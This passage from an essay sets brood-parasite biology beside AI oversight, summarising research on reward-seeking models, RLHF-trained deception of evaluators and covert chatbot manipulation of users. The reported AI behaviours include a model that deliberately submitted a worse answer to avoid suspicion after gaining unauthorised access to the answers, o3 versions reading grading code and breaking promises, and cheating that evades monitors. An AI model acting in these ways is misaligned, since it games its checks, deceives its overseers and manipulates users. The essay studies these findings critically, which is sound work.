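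Their 2016 model adds farmers, which attack nests before laying and don't come back afterwards. Accepting farmers' eggs therefore protects nothing, so hosts should reject them. Abou Chakra and colleagues conclude that if a host population accepts parasites, retaliation must be the reason. This conclusion is too strong, because hosts in the same model also accept whenever rejection lowers their fitness more than raising the parasite would, and real hosts may fail to recognise the egg. The sharp distinction between farmers and retaliators also depends on the assumption that farmers never return. If cowbirds in Illinois go back and destroy any nest without a cowbird egg, farming would favour acceptance too.

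Hoover and Robinson's experiment couldn't test whether hosts learn from retaliation, because the researchers removed the eggs themselves and the warblers accept cowbirds from the start. But it suggests that $k$ could be close to 1 for cowbirds. Cowbirds already watch nests to time their laying, so checking on an egg may take little extra effort.

### Reducing the harm without rejecting the parasite

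A host that can't safely remove a parasite may still be able to limit the damage. Biologists call this tolerance, as opposed to resistance, which means keeping the parasite out or removing it. Accepting an egg alone doesn't count as tolerance, because a reed warbler that raises a cuckoo still loses its own brood. Tolerance needn't harm the parasite, so it may not set off an arms race as egg rejection does. *The evolution of acceptance and tolerance in hosts of avian brood parasites* (2016) concludes that the two kinds of defence can have contrasting evolutionary consequences.

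Researchers can measure tolerance by how steeply the number of host fledglings falls with each extra parasite egg in the nest. *Evolution of tolerance by magpies to brood parasitism by great spotted cuckoos* (Soler, Martín-Gálvez and colleagues, 2011) used this measure to compare nine magpie populations. Magpies tolerated cuckoo eggs better where parasitism was more common, as we would expect if tolerance had evolved in response to it. A population's tolerance was unrelated to how often it rejected model eggs. The comparison can't show what the more tolerant magpies did differently, or rule out that some other difference between the sites explains the pattern.

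*An experimental test of host's life history traits modulation* (Expósito-Granados, Parejo and colleagues, 2017) tested whether magpies adjust their clutches when they hear cuckoos nearby. The researchers played great spotted cuckoo calls at 23 nests, the calls of the harmless hoopoe at 14, and nothing at 17. The cuckoo calls had no detectable effect on the number or size of the eggs the magpies laid. Magpies rejected a model cuckoo egg about equally often in all three groups (35%, 36% and 41%). With so few nests, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

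Hosts can't reduce their losses by laying smaller clutches more often, although several biologists have proposed this. *The Evolution of Clutch Size in Hosts of Avian Brood Parasites* (Medina, Langmore and colleagues, 2017) explains why it doesn't work. A bird that lays four clutches of five eggs in her life and a bird that lays five clutches of four both lay 20 eggs. If a cuckoo destroys one clutch of each, the first bird is left with 15 eggs and the second with 16. But the second bird also gives cuckoos more chances because she nests more often. If each clutch has a one-in-four chance of being lost, both birds are left with an average of 15 eggs.

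Their fuller model predicts that hosts should lay clutches at least as large as those of other birds. A comparison of 828 species matched this prediction. Hosts in general did not lay smaller clutches, and those with the most harmful parasites laid larger ones.

Other kinds of tolerance are possible. *When resistance is futile*, for example, mentions host chicks that compete better for food. But Avilés (2018) reviewed the evidence in *Can hosts tolerate avian brood parasites?* and judged it scarce and inconclusive.

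### Do cuckoo chicks protect crows?

Great spotted cuckoos also lay in the nests of carrion crows, which are more than twice their weight and don't reject the cuckoo eggs. The crows in northern Spain may have no reason to reject them. In *Formal comment to Soler et al*, Canestrari, Bolopo and colleagues (2017) defend their earlier finding that a cuckoo chick can help the crow chicks it grows up with.

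In 16 years of records, 76% of broods with a cuckoo produced at least one young crow, compared with 54% of broods without a cuckoo. Among these successful broods, those with a cuckoo produced fewer crows on average (2.07 against 2.56). Multiplying the success rate by this average gives 1.58 young crows per brood with a cuckoo and 1.38 per brood without, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

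The team then moved cuckoo hatchlings between nests. Of the nests that received one, 71% succeeded, compared with 38% of unparasitised nests left alone. Taking cuckoos away lowered the success rate from 61% to 31%. The researchers attributed the benefit to a foul-smelling liquid that cuckoo chicks release when grabbed. Cats, crows and birds of prey mostly refused meat treated with it.

Soler, de Neve and colleagues (2017), in *Great spotted cuckoo nestlings have no antipredatory effect*, found no such protection from predators in 736 magpie nests and 120 crow nests in southern Spain. Once the chicks had hatched, predators took broods with and without cuckoos about equally often, and adding a cuckoo chick made no difference to predation for either host. In that area, crow nests with a cuckoo fledge about half as many crows as nests without one (1.6 against 3.1).

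Soler and colleagues also questioned the northern experiment. Cuckoos hatch before crows, so removing a cuckoo may have left some parents without a chick, and they might then have defended the nest less. Parents that received a cuckoo early might have defended their nest more. Canestrari and colleagues replied that 9 of the 16 nests that lost a cuckoo already held a crow chick, and that these failed about as often as the other seven (67% and 71%). Nests that received a cuckoo also did equally well whether or not a crow chick had hatched. Even if a cuckoo chick makes the parents defend the nest harder, the crows still benefit from having it.

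The southern results are weak evidence against protection in crows because predators took only 7 of the 66 crow broods in the survey and 4 of the 59 in the experiment, which left little predation for a cuckoo to prevent. The magpie sample was much larger, but the main predator of magpie nests there is the carrion crow, which seems to be the least sensitive to the liquid.

Both teams agree that the outcome may depend on local predators. Canestrari and colleagues reanalysed their data and found that nests with a cuckoo produced more crows than nests without one only in years when more than about 65% of nests failed. In safer years, a crow would do better without the cuckoo.

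## How far does the comparison with AI oversight hold?

No one seems to have published work that applies research on brood parasites to AI oversight, although economists and lawyers have compared AI systems with hired agents, and AI researchers have used evolutionary theory to describe how training changes a system. We therefore have to check the comparison one part at a time.

### Telling honest work from exploitation

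Hosts struggle to recognize a parasite's egg when it falls within the range of variation of their own. Honest and exploitative AI systems can be even harder to tell apart. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model a reward-seeker if it does whatever it expects its grader, the process that scores its work, to reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeker behaves exactly like a model that does what they intend. In the threshold model for eggs, the gap $\delta$ between the two distributions would then be zero, and no threshold could separate them.

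A system can also make its work look less suspicious. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from the AI company Anthropic in which a model got unauthorised access to the correct answers. It then deliberately handed in a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

The two kinds of error do unequal harm for overseers too, so an overseer should also reject work when the probability that it is exploitative exceeds $C/(B+C)$. This threshold was one in four for a reed warbler. If refusing good work wastes one hour and approving exploitative work does 99 hours' worth of damage, an overseer should refuse anything with more than a 1% chance of being exploitative. But a warbler can lose no more than its brood, while an overseer may have little idea how much harm a system could do, and therefore what value to use for $B$.

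It is less clear that exploitation by AI is rare. As with parasitism, the rate varies with the setting. In tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to reveal reward-seeking, versions of OpenAI's o3 model searched for or read the grading code in up to a third of samples. We can't infer from this how often such a model would exploit someone in ordinary use.

### Selection during training

Hosts shape cuckoo eggs by throwing out the ones that look wrong. Training has a mathematically similar effect. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that traits change during reinforcement learning according to the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average of a population. Let $s$ be how strongly an answer shows some trait, and let $\omega$ be the probability that the model gives that answer after a training step,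 divided by the probability before it. The average level of the trait, $T$, then changes by

$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

A trait therefore becomes more common if the answers that show it tend to be the ones that training makes more likely, even if nobody meant to reward it. (The full equation has a second term for cases where an answer's own score changes, which can happen when researchers measure a trait inside the model instead of in its answers.)

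Suppose 10% of cuckoo eggs match the host's well, and hosts accept 80% of these but only 40% of the rest. Hosts then accept 44% of cuckoo eggs overall, so they accept well-matched eggs at 1.8 times the average rate. If daughters lay eggs like their mothers', the share of good matches rises from 10% to 18% in one generation. The share of an AI system's answers that hide their flaws well would also rise from 10% to 18% if judges approved answers at the same rates and training made each answer more likely in proportion to its approval.

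Soubki and colleagues first checked the equation on a toy system that chose among 16 possible answers to each of 512 prompts. The reward depended only on quality, but a trait that tended to accompany good answers spread anyway, and one that tended to accompany bad answers declined. A trait that no answer showed could not spread at all, much as cuckoo-finches can't benefit from olive-green eggs that none of them lay. The researchers then trained a small language model on arithmetic problems that came with someone else's suggested answer. They rewarded only correct answers, and the equation closely tracked changes in the model's tendency to follow wrong suggestions. (They do use a bird to explain the idea, but it is the long-tailed widowbird, whose females prefer males with long tails.)

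People also select AI systems when they decide which ones to keep using. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models this with a population of copies of one agent, such as an assistant that can either send a document or withhold it. All the copies face the same situation at once, so if they all do the thing people don't reward, none survives. Suppose each copy sends the document with probability $f$, people reward sending in a share $p$ of generations, and only copies that do the rewarded thing persist. Long-run growth then depends on

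$$p\ln f + (1-p)\ln(1-f)$$

which is greatest when $f = p$. If people mistakenly reward sending a confidential document 30% of the time, the most successful assistant sends it 30% of the time.

### Does training teach models to please their graders?

These models show how approval could shape behaviour, but not whether real systems come to aim at approval itself. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found a way to measure this.

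Researchers trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards one thing and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, that wants the opposite. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. None of the documents described how AI models behave, so the copies had no examples of such behavior to imitate. If each copy then does what the grader in its own documents rewards, the model is following the grader's preference over the other authority's.

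The researchers first tried this method on models they had trained to please a particular authority. It identified the right authority in most tests, but it worked less well for a model trained to please users.

They then applied it to four versions of o3 saved at different stages of one training run, which included no safety training. The preferences concerned harmless points of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more strongly with the grader. Their choices changed much less when the conflict was between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership.

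Another test was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could complete its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

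When the documents described a grader that rewards honesty, the late version kept its promise more often than the early one. Someone who tested only that condition would conclude that training had made the model more honest. The late version had already broken its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents didn't make it dishonest. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour.

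Two models that had learned to cheat on coding tests gave similar results. One shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. The other shifted by 15 points, compared with 2.

This is good evidence that training can make a model more responsive to its grader, but the o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried the experiment on Olmo 3, a model whose developers have published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model is hard to interpret, because the model may not seek reward or the documents may not have worked on it.

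*Physics of RL* suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, which might explain why some training would produce it and other training would not. In its toy model, reward-seeking can come to dominate if the training is varied enough, even if it is very unlikely at first. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common.

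One cuckoo egg can't match the eggs of every host species, so the common cuckoo has divided into lines of females that specialise in particular hosts. But an AI system that can work out what each grader rewards doesn't need to specialise, and giving it many different checks may even strengthen its habit of working this out.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A cuckoo chick always exploits its host, but an AI system may be wholly honest, and a dishonest one may do mostly good work. A single piece of work can also be both useful and harmful, like the tidy database with an extra password. An overseer therefore has to judge both the system and each piece of its work.

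Suppose half of all systems are honest and the other half exploit their position in 5% of tasks. If the overseer's check never misses exploitation, 20 clean tasks reduce the chance that a system is exploitative from 50% to 26%. If the check misses half of all exploitation, the chance falls only to 38%. If the system behaves well whenever it expects a check, the chance doesn't fall at all. But one confirmed case gives the overseer reason to recheck everything the system and its other copies have done.

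Developers also build the agent and can retrain or examine it. They can make two copies of a model, give them opposite beliefs about what overseers reject and compare the results, which a warbler cannot do with a cuckoo. Højmark and colleagues also describe work on Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, in which researchers found internal signs that the model distinguished tasks that were easy to cheat on from those that were not.

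Overseers can also share what they find more widely than reed warblers, whose warnings reach only the birds that can see or hear them. For example, when vigji failed to reproduce the o3 result less than five months after it appeared, the code, documents and every test output were posted online for anyone to use.

Unlike a warbler, which can't breed without exposing its nest to cuckoos, people can refuse to delegate. If honest help saves ten hours and exploitation wastes ninety, then delegating without any checking saves time on average only when fewer than one task in ten is exploitative. But refusing means losing the benefits of honest help, and that loss may be more damaging if competitors keep delegating.

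The two cases also differ in speed. Hosts' inherited defences and cuckoos' eggs change only over generations, and a female cuckoo lays just a handful of eggs each season. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training run in which an AI model made more than 100 million attempts at tasks in four weeks. Unlike hosts, overseers can change their checks during such a run, and they may need to. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) explains that penalising the cheating a monitor detects can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

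Finally, a cuckoo can't plan for the effect of selection on its descendants, but some AI systems reason about something similar. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, found that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally considered, without prompting, how its actions might affect later versions of itself. In their examples, it seemed to be protecting what it took to be the developers' goals. But a system with harmful goals could use the same reasoning to behave well until training ended.

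### Does a cleverer agent take more?

We might expect a principal to lose more as its agent becomes more capable. Economists measure part of this loss as agency rents, the extra an agent earns because the principal can't see everything the agent knows and does.

Suppose doing a job properly costs a worker 10. The job looks successful 90% of the time if the worker makes an effort and 50% of the time if not. An employer who could see the effort would pay 10 for it. One who sees only the result has to offer a bonus $w$ for apparent success, and it must be large enough that effort pays:

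$$(0.9 - 0.5)\,w \ge 10$$

The smallest such bonus is 25. A worker who makes the effort earns 22.5 on average, which is 12.5 more than the effort costs. That 12.5 is the agency rent. (This assumes that the employer can't fine the worker for failure.)

A worker's added skill could lower or raise the rent, depending on whether it goes into doing the work or making it look done. If skill halves the cost of effort, the rent falls to 6.25. If it instead makes careless work look successful 80% of the time, the bonus has to rise to 100, and the rent rises to 80.

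Robin Hanson, an economist, argues in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that economists have found no general tendency for smarter agents to cause more trouble. He was replying to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who fears that AI systems will pursue goals that are easy to measure, learn to manipulate the people who check them and gradually gain influence over society. Hanson expects agency rents to grow roughly in line with the value of what agents do, so principals would still benefit overall. He points out that economists' models usually assume perfectly rational agents and still predict modest rents. He suspects that a twelve-year-old monarch, for example, would do better with more capable advisers.

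Critics reply that these models leave out what people fear about AI. Most assume that courts will enforce any contract, but courts may be unable to do so against a sufficiently powerful system. The models also usually assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, so we can't use them to estimate how likely a harmful surprise is. Few include a principal who reasons less well than the agent. To learn from the example of the young monarch, critics say, we would need to know whether child rulers lost their thrones more often than adult ones. They also argue that Christiano's scenario doesn't need unusually large rents, because AI systems could accumulate ordinary ones and use them later. Hanson regards the objection about assumptions as a generic excuse for ignoring a large literature, and thinks that anyone who considers AI a special case should show why.

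Hanson is right that greater ability needn't make an agent worse for its principal, as the example in which effort is easier for the agent shows. But as the critics point out, a model in which the principal knows all the agent's options can't rule out surprises.

Research on hosts supports the narrower claim that better disguise makes exploitation harder to stop, but the damage is still limited by how often it happens and how much the parasite can take. In the threshold model, the reed warbler has a 6% risk of parasitism. When the two kinds of egg differ by two standard deviations, it loses an average of 0.11 eggs per nest through its mistakes. If better mimicry halves the difference, the loss rises to 0.17. It need never exceed 0.18 (6% of the three eggs lost by keeping a cuckoo's egg), because the warbler could always keep every egg. A more capable AI system may also get access to more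 money, data or computers, which would raise the limit on the damage it could do.

We can't learn from cuckoos whether this outweighs the benefits of a more capable agent, because a cuckoo does nothing useful for a warbler. For AI we have to consider ability and intentions separately. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024), Oliver Sourbut, Lewis Hammond and Harriet Wood model several principals who each delegate to an agent that then interacts with the other agents. They measure alignment (how similar the players' preferences are) separately from capability (how good the players are at satisfying them), and show how both affect the principals' welfare.

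AI agents now take on tasks from other AI agents as well as from people. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies principal-agent theory from economics to both kinds of delegation. It uses "agency loss" for the gap between what the principal intended and what the system does, and attributes this gap to hidden information and conflicting goals. It also argues that economists already had definitions for some kinds of AI scheming that researchers have recently given new names. Kolt, a legal scholar, draws on both this theory and the law of agency in *Governing AI Agents*.

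### Which findings carry over?

| Finding about hosts | Does it apply to overseers? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The best threshold depends on the base rate and the cost of each error | Yes | The arithmetic is the same, though overseers may not know the values |
| Checks favour whatever passes them | Yes | The Price equation describes both, and training can work much faster |
| Skill at spotting one kind of difference may not extend to others | Probably | A test with one kind of planted fault covers only that kind |
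| Acceptance doesn't prove that the host missed the parasite | Yes | An overseer may also notice a flaw and let it pass |
| Defences weaken when parasites become rare | In part | Overseers can keep records and schedule checks, but may still grow careless |
| A host can learn the parasite's appearance as its own | In part | An overseer can compare several systems, but they may share the same fault |
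| Distinctive eggs defeat even a good mimic | In part | Overseers would need a mark of honest work that a dishonest system can't copy |
| It can pay to keep a parasite when removing it does more harm | In part | Shutting a system down may stop useful work, even if the system never retaliates |
| The parasite always exploits its host | No | A system may be honest, or exploitative only sometimes |
| A host can lose at most its own brood | No | The possible loss depends on what the system can reach |
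| The parasite can't anticipate how selection will change it | No | Some AI systems reason about their graders and their own training |
| The host can't inspect or redesign the parasite | No | Developers can examine, copy and retrain a system |

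## Do people notice when an AI system manipulates them?

Research on hosts suggests three predictions about people who use or check AI systems. First, people who judge a system's work should wrongly accept more of it after developers train the system on human approval. Second, people should often miss manipulation that looks like good help, just as hosts keep eggs that look like their own. Third, signals that win approval, such as praise or confidence, should still work when a system exaggerates them, just as a cuckoo chick's rapid begging still works on hosts.

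*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu et al., 2025) distinguishes manipulation, which is covert and serves a hidden aim, from open persuasion. Many experiments measure only whether an AI system changes what people believe or do. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), for example, recorded whether people changed their beliefs, signed petitions, donated, invested or bought a health supplement. These outcomes measure the system's influence, but people may have known it was trying to persuade them. To test the predictions, we also need to know what they noticed and how often they suspected an honest system.

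### Training on human approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback and asked people to judge the models' output from before and after the training. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements and didn't know which version of the model had produced the output.

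The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One imitated people's judgements of similar answers, and the other the preferences of visitors to a public website that compares chatbots. For programming, the reward depended on passing two very simple tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on simple tests of their own.

| Task and reward | Wrong work approved, before and after training | All mistaken judgements, before and after training |
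|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The middle column covers incorrect work that evaluators accepted, while the last column also includes correct work that they rejected. Evaluators approved the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often after the models were trained, although the work was hardly any more likely to be correct. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become lazier. The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers, and their faulty programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the evaluators' tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct instead, the remaining errors misled people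 far less often.

These results fit the prediction closely, but Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems with the question-answering experiments. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the training code cut each passage to less than a tenth of its usual length. In about 87% of cases, what remained did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models never saw the passage. A model trained this way can still learn to write convincing answers, even though it has little chance of learning to answer correctly.

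Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, using full passages and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw the reward rise while accuracy fell. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance and the original pattern still didn't return. This suggests that the original result depends on details of the setup.

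They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the other two models, so they can't say whether people's false approvals would still have risen. The problem was milder in the programming experiment, where about a third of the task descriptions were cut short. Wen and colleagues told them that the reward models' information was limited by design, because real evaluators also have limited information.

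That defence has some force for tasks that nobody can check properly. But unlike a cuckoo, which can't lay a warbler's egg, a model can satisfy its judges by doing the work well. Training on approval should therefore raise acceptance errors mainly where good work is much harder to learn than work that only looks good.

### Steering people towards a choice

Sabour and colleagues tested whether people notice when an AI system has a hidden aim. They gave 233 participants imaginary decisions about either money or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, talked to an AI agent and rated them again. One agent tried to help, another secretly promoted a harmful option, and a third did the same but was also given a list of established psychological tactics.

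| Decision and agent | Switched to a harmful option | Found the agent helpful | Mentioned a possible hidden motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money, honest agent | 28.3% | 97.5% | 0% |
| Money, hidden aim | 61.4% | 86.8% | 13.2% |
| Money, hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 78.9% | 28.9% |
| Emotional, honest agent | 12.8% | 87.1% | 2.5% |
| Emotional, hidden aim | 42.3% | 86.4% | 8.1% |
| Emotional, hidden aim and tactics | 41.5% | 75.6% | 9.7% |

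(The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for switches in the first two rows, but the gap between the agents remains large.)

The last column gives a rough measure of both kinds of error. Very few people suspected the honest agent, but between 71% and 92% of those who met a manipulative one didn't mention a hidden motive. The true share who missed it is probably lower, because the researchers never asked about motives and some people may have had suspicions they didn't mention. For emotional decisions, the differences in suspicion could be due to chance.

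In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book to receive, using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. A random fifth of the books on offer were "sponsored". Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Reported bias |
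|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 11.7% |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 10.7% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 22.3% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 39.9% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 14.6% |

The neutral chatbot provides the nearest thing to a false-alarm rate. It's an imperfect one, because that chatbot did put sponsored books first and some of the people who reported bias may have spotted this. With the rate at 10.7%, we can use the bell-curve model for eggs to estimate how different a manipulative conversation looks from a neutral one. If $z$ converts a share of people into the matching number of standard deviations, the gap is

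$$\delta = z(\text{reported bias, persuasion}) - z(\text{reported bias, no persuasion})$$

The gap is −1.05 + 1.24, or about 0.2, for the chatbot that hid its persuasion, and about 0.5 for the one that made no effort to hide it. Both are smaller than the gap of 1 that represented good mimicry in the egg example. A person with these participants' threshold would miss 85% of the hidden persuasion, and a more suspicious person would accuse neutral chatbots almost as often as manipulative ones.

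Most participants had trouble noticing any bias, but those who reported it could often identify which books were sponsored. The books they named were sponsored 80% of the time when the chatbot didn't hide its intent to persuade, and 68% of the time when it did.

These readers may have had little harm to notice, however. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse than the others on average. When offered a dollar instead of their book, participants kept the book about equally often in every group. After participants learned which books the system had promoted, about 5 percentage points fewer of those in the three persuasion groups kept theirs. Some people evidently minded, but most did not change their decision.

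A chatbot can also steer people towards something plainly worse. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) offered people two virtual index funds, one designed to be better than the other. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund reduced the share who chose the better one by almost 30 percentage points. Human advisers with a financial incentive to promote a fund were less effective. This is strong evidence that the chatbot influenced people, but it provides little evidence about whether they noticed.

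Noticing the manipulation may not help much either. Werner, Soraperra and colleagues ran an early experiment on AI shopping advice (*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, 2024). According to *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026), even participants who recognised the steering often chose the promoted product. Similarly, some host birds peck at a foreign egg and then keep it.

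### Flattery and the thumbs-up button

Flattery is a harder test because people may enjoy it even when they recognise it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 50% more than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, one of which used real conflicts from the participants' own lives, flattering models made people less willing to repair their relationship with the other person in the conflict. Yet participants rated the flattering answers as better, trusted the model more and were keener to use it again.

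Poonsiriwong and colleagues measured whether people noticed manipulation during the conversation itself. Their 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot. Ten of its 28 replies followed a script that called for manipulation, such as flattery, favouring a brand or claiming to have human memories. Participants could click a flag beside any suspicious reply, but 120 of them never flagged a manipulative one. As a group, the participants flagged only 4% of the flattering replies and followed the accompanying recommendation 77% of the time.

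The manipulation was visible to people who looked for it. Two coders checked a sample of replies for manipulation, and each agreed with the script about 95% of the time. But participants were busy with another task, and some may have noticed manipulation without clicking. The 77% figure is also hard to interpret because no group received the same recommendations without flattery. In a national trial that Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite, up to 79% of participants followed ordinary chatbot advice after a single conversation.

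Ratings from real conversations suggest that users often approve of help that could weaken their own judgement. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an AI classifier to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for exchanges that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgements or lead them to act against their values. Severe cases of the most common kind, false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

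The team then examined more than 500,000 exchanges that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Exchanges with moderate or severe potential for these harms received more thumbs up than average. So did exchanges in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. But approval was well below average when users had acted on the AI's advice in ways that conflicted with their values, and many of these users expressed regret. Some had sent a message the AI wrote for them and then felt it didn't sound like them.

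This pattern is consistent with people approving of harm they haven't recognised, but the data can't prove it. People who rate conversations may not be typical, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer. In many cases the user had also asked the AI to decide or write the message, so the exchange was not necessarily manipulative.

To test whether training on such ratings would make the problem worse, Sharma and colleagues examined a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each and selected those the reward model scored highest. The selected answers were about as disempowering as the rest. This counts against a simple version of the prediction, in which any training on approval increases the harm. It also means that this reward model would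 do little to remove the harm.

### Does exaggeration work?

*When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found that people were more susceptible when the manipulative framing was stronger. Appeals to authority and emotion had the largest effects, and some effects remained a week later. Salvi and colleagues found a similar pattern. Chatbots that had to hide their intent used a milder sales pitch and sold fewer sponsored books, but fewer people reported bias. A stronger pitch therefore seems to work better but to be easier to notice.

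It isn't clear that lavish praise explains the chatbots' success, because nearly every open sales pitch in the book experiment used superlatives for the sponsored books, leaving too little variation to measure their effect. Success was most closely associated with how the chatbots presented the alternatives. They added caveats to the other books or described them in flat, unappealing terms. A participant watching for enthusiasm could easily miss this.

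In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, adding psychological tactics didn't make people switch to harmful options more often. In the decisions about money, it did make them more suspicious, with 29% mentioning a hidden motive compared with 13% without the tactics. (The tactics did shift people's ratings of the financial options somewhat further, so they may have had a small effect.)

People can also notice extreme flattery. Poonsiriwong and colleagues note that OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update after it too readily endorsed users' harmful or delusional statements. The prediction from hosts therefore holds only up to a point, since people respond to exaggerated signals but become suspicious when the exaggeration is too great.

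### Warnings and training

Poonsiriwong and colleagues also tested whether a second AI system can protect people. This system read the conversation and, when it detected manipulation, made a cartoon dog bark and displayed a short warning. Each group had 30 people. Those who could dismiss the warnings followed 53.7% of the manipulative recommendations, compared with 71.7% for those who got no help. Half of the people without help chose a hotel that was worse and more expensive, compared with 13% of those with warnings.

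Making people write a reply to each warning seemed, if anything, to weaken the benefit. These people followed 63% of the recommendations, which was not clearly different from either of the other groups. People who instead learned about the tactics beforehand followed about 60%, but the difference from the unaided group could be due to chance.

None of these measures clearly increased the number of manipulative replies that people flagged. The warnings may have changed people's choices without improving their own ability to detect manipulation. They may also have made people more reluctant to follow any advice. The experiment measured compliance only with manipulative recommendations, so it can't distinguish better detection from a stricter threshold for accepting advice. The egg experiments on grey bushchats had a similar problem.

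The warning system made both kinds of error itself. In the group with dismissible warnings, it missed an average of 1.3 of the 10 scripted manipulations and raised about four alarms over the other 18 replies. That is a detection rate of 87% and a false-alarm rate of 23%, if we take the script as correct. How useful such warnings are depends on how common manipulation is. If a share $p$ of replies is manipulative, the chance that a warning is right is

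$$\frac{0.87\,p}{0.87\,p + 0.23\,(1-p)}$$

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined how companion apps reply when users say goodbye. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies were manipulative, with a range from 13.5% to 59%, while a sixth app produced none. If 37.4% of replies were manipulative, about 69% of warnings would be right. If only one reply in a thousand were manipulative, as might happen in a better-behaved system, fewer than one warning in 250 would be right.

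Telling people that a chatbot has a motive has mixed effects. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 participants, found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive. But Greubel and colleagues found that their chatbot was just as influential when participants knew it came from a bank with an interest in their choice. In the book experiment, a warning and labels raised the share who reported bias from 22% to 40%, but the fall in sponsored choices was small enough to be due to chance. People may have known which books were sponsored without realising that the sponsorship was why the chatbot described the other books unenthusiastically.

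What people report afterwards may also be unreliable. In the transparency experiment, 29.5% of the participants who had seen no label identifying the chatbot as AI later said they had seen one. Nearly all of them knew they were talking to an AI, so they may have assumed there had been a label. Studies that ask about manipulation only at the end could record similar mistakes.

The most encouraging evidence comes from teaching people about manipulative tactics in advance, which psychologists call inoculation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 participants, in which inoculation helped people tell reliable information from misinformation without making them distrust everything. In the egg model's terms, inoculation widened the gap between good and bad items instead of just moving the threshold. However, Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite five experiments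 with 7,286 participants in which people learned to recognise emotional manipulation but got better at telling true from false only if they were also reminded to think about accuracy. Most of this research used fixed material such as social media posts, not conversations in which useful and manipulative replies alternate.

*The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) explains that the effects of inoculation can also fade as people forget the lesson and meet new propaganda, so they need to repeat it. No one knows how long the benefit of the barking dog lasts, because the experiment took only 30 to 40 minutes. Earlier research on computer security suggests that people gradually pay less attention to repeated warnings, although changing how the warnings look can slow this.

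## Do overseers notice when an AI system takes more than it was given?

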